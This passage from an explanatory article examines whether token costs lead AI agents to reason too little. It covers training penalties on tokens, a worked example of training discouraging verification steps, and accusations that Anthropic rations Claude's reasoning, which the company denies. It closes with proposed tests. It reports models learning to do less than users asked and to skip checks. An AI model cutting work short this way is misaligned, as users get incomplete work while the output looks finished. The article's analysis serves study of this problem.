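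If agents do reason too little, the most obvious possible cause is the cost of reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told Fortune that developers train models to solve problems without too much computation "for obvious economic reasons", and that this goal can conflict with what users ask for. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders tended to prefer longer answers, so models learned to write more. This raised costs, so developers pushed for shorter answers. If they push too hard, he said, the model starts to do less than the user asked.

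A small calculation shows how such pressure could work in training. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens. Checking the refunds and reports takes 8,000 tokens and raises the chance of passing from 90% to 95%. The check adds 0.05 points on average but loses 0.08 to the token penalty, so training discourages it. With half the penalty, it would lose only 0.04, and training would favour it. If the tests cover only invoices, checking refunds adds no points, so any token penalty would discourage it.

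Some developers of open-weight models use rewards of this kind. According to Sun and colleagues, Kimi K3's training penalised attempts that went over a token budget, and Inkling's penalised each token. It is not publicly known whether similar penalties shaped Claude, and neither Bengio nor Singhal offered evidence about a particular model.

Cost can also influence the settings of a finished product. Anthropic's reasons for choosing medium effort included speed and lower token use, and it set the word limit to try to make a wordy model more concise. Flat subscriptions give a company another reason to economise. In benvanik's analysis, the March usage would have cost an estimated $42,121 at ordinary per-token prices, but the user paid $400. Critics accused Anthropic of cutting reasoning when its computers were busy. Nolan reported in April that a spokesperson denied that the company degrades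 its models to meet demand.

The analysis offers only weak support for that accusation. The estimated length of the reasoning varied more from hour to hour after Claude Code hid it, which Claude took as a sign of rationing. But the estimates were 18% lower outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what users had suspected. The 1 a.m. figure, by far the highest, comes from only 13 blocks. The user may also have done different work at different times of day.

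Reducing reasoning does not always save money, either. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Luna made extra calls that raised the cost of the easy tasks to 4.6 times the cost at low effort. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at both low and extra-high effort, it cost more than four times as much to run at extra-high. A company that wanted to cut costs would have good reason to avoid the highest setting, but less reason to turn reasoning off.

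The two versions of the cost explanation need different tests. To test the training version, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, only one with a penalty for tokens, and compare how often each skips callers or stops early when both run at the same length limit. To test the rationing version, outsiders could send identical requests at fixed settings throughout the day, half through a subscription and half through the API, and record how many reasoning tokens each request used. If Anthropic's denial is right, the counts should not depend on the time of day or on whether a request went through a subscription or the API.
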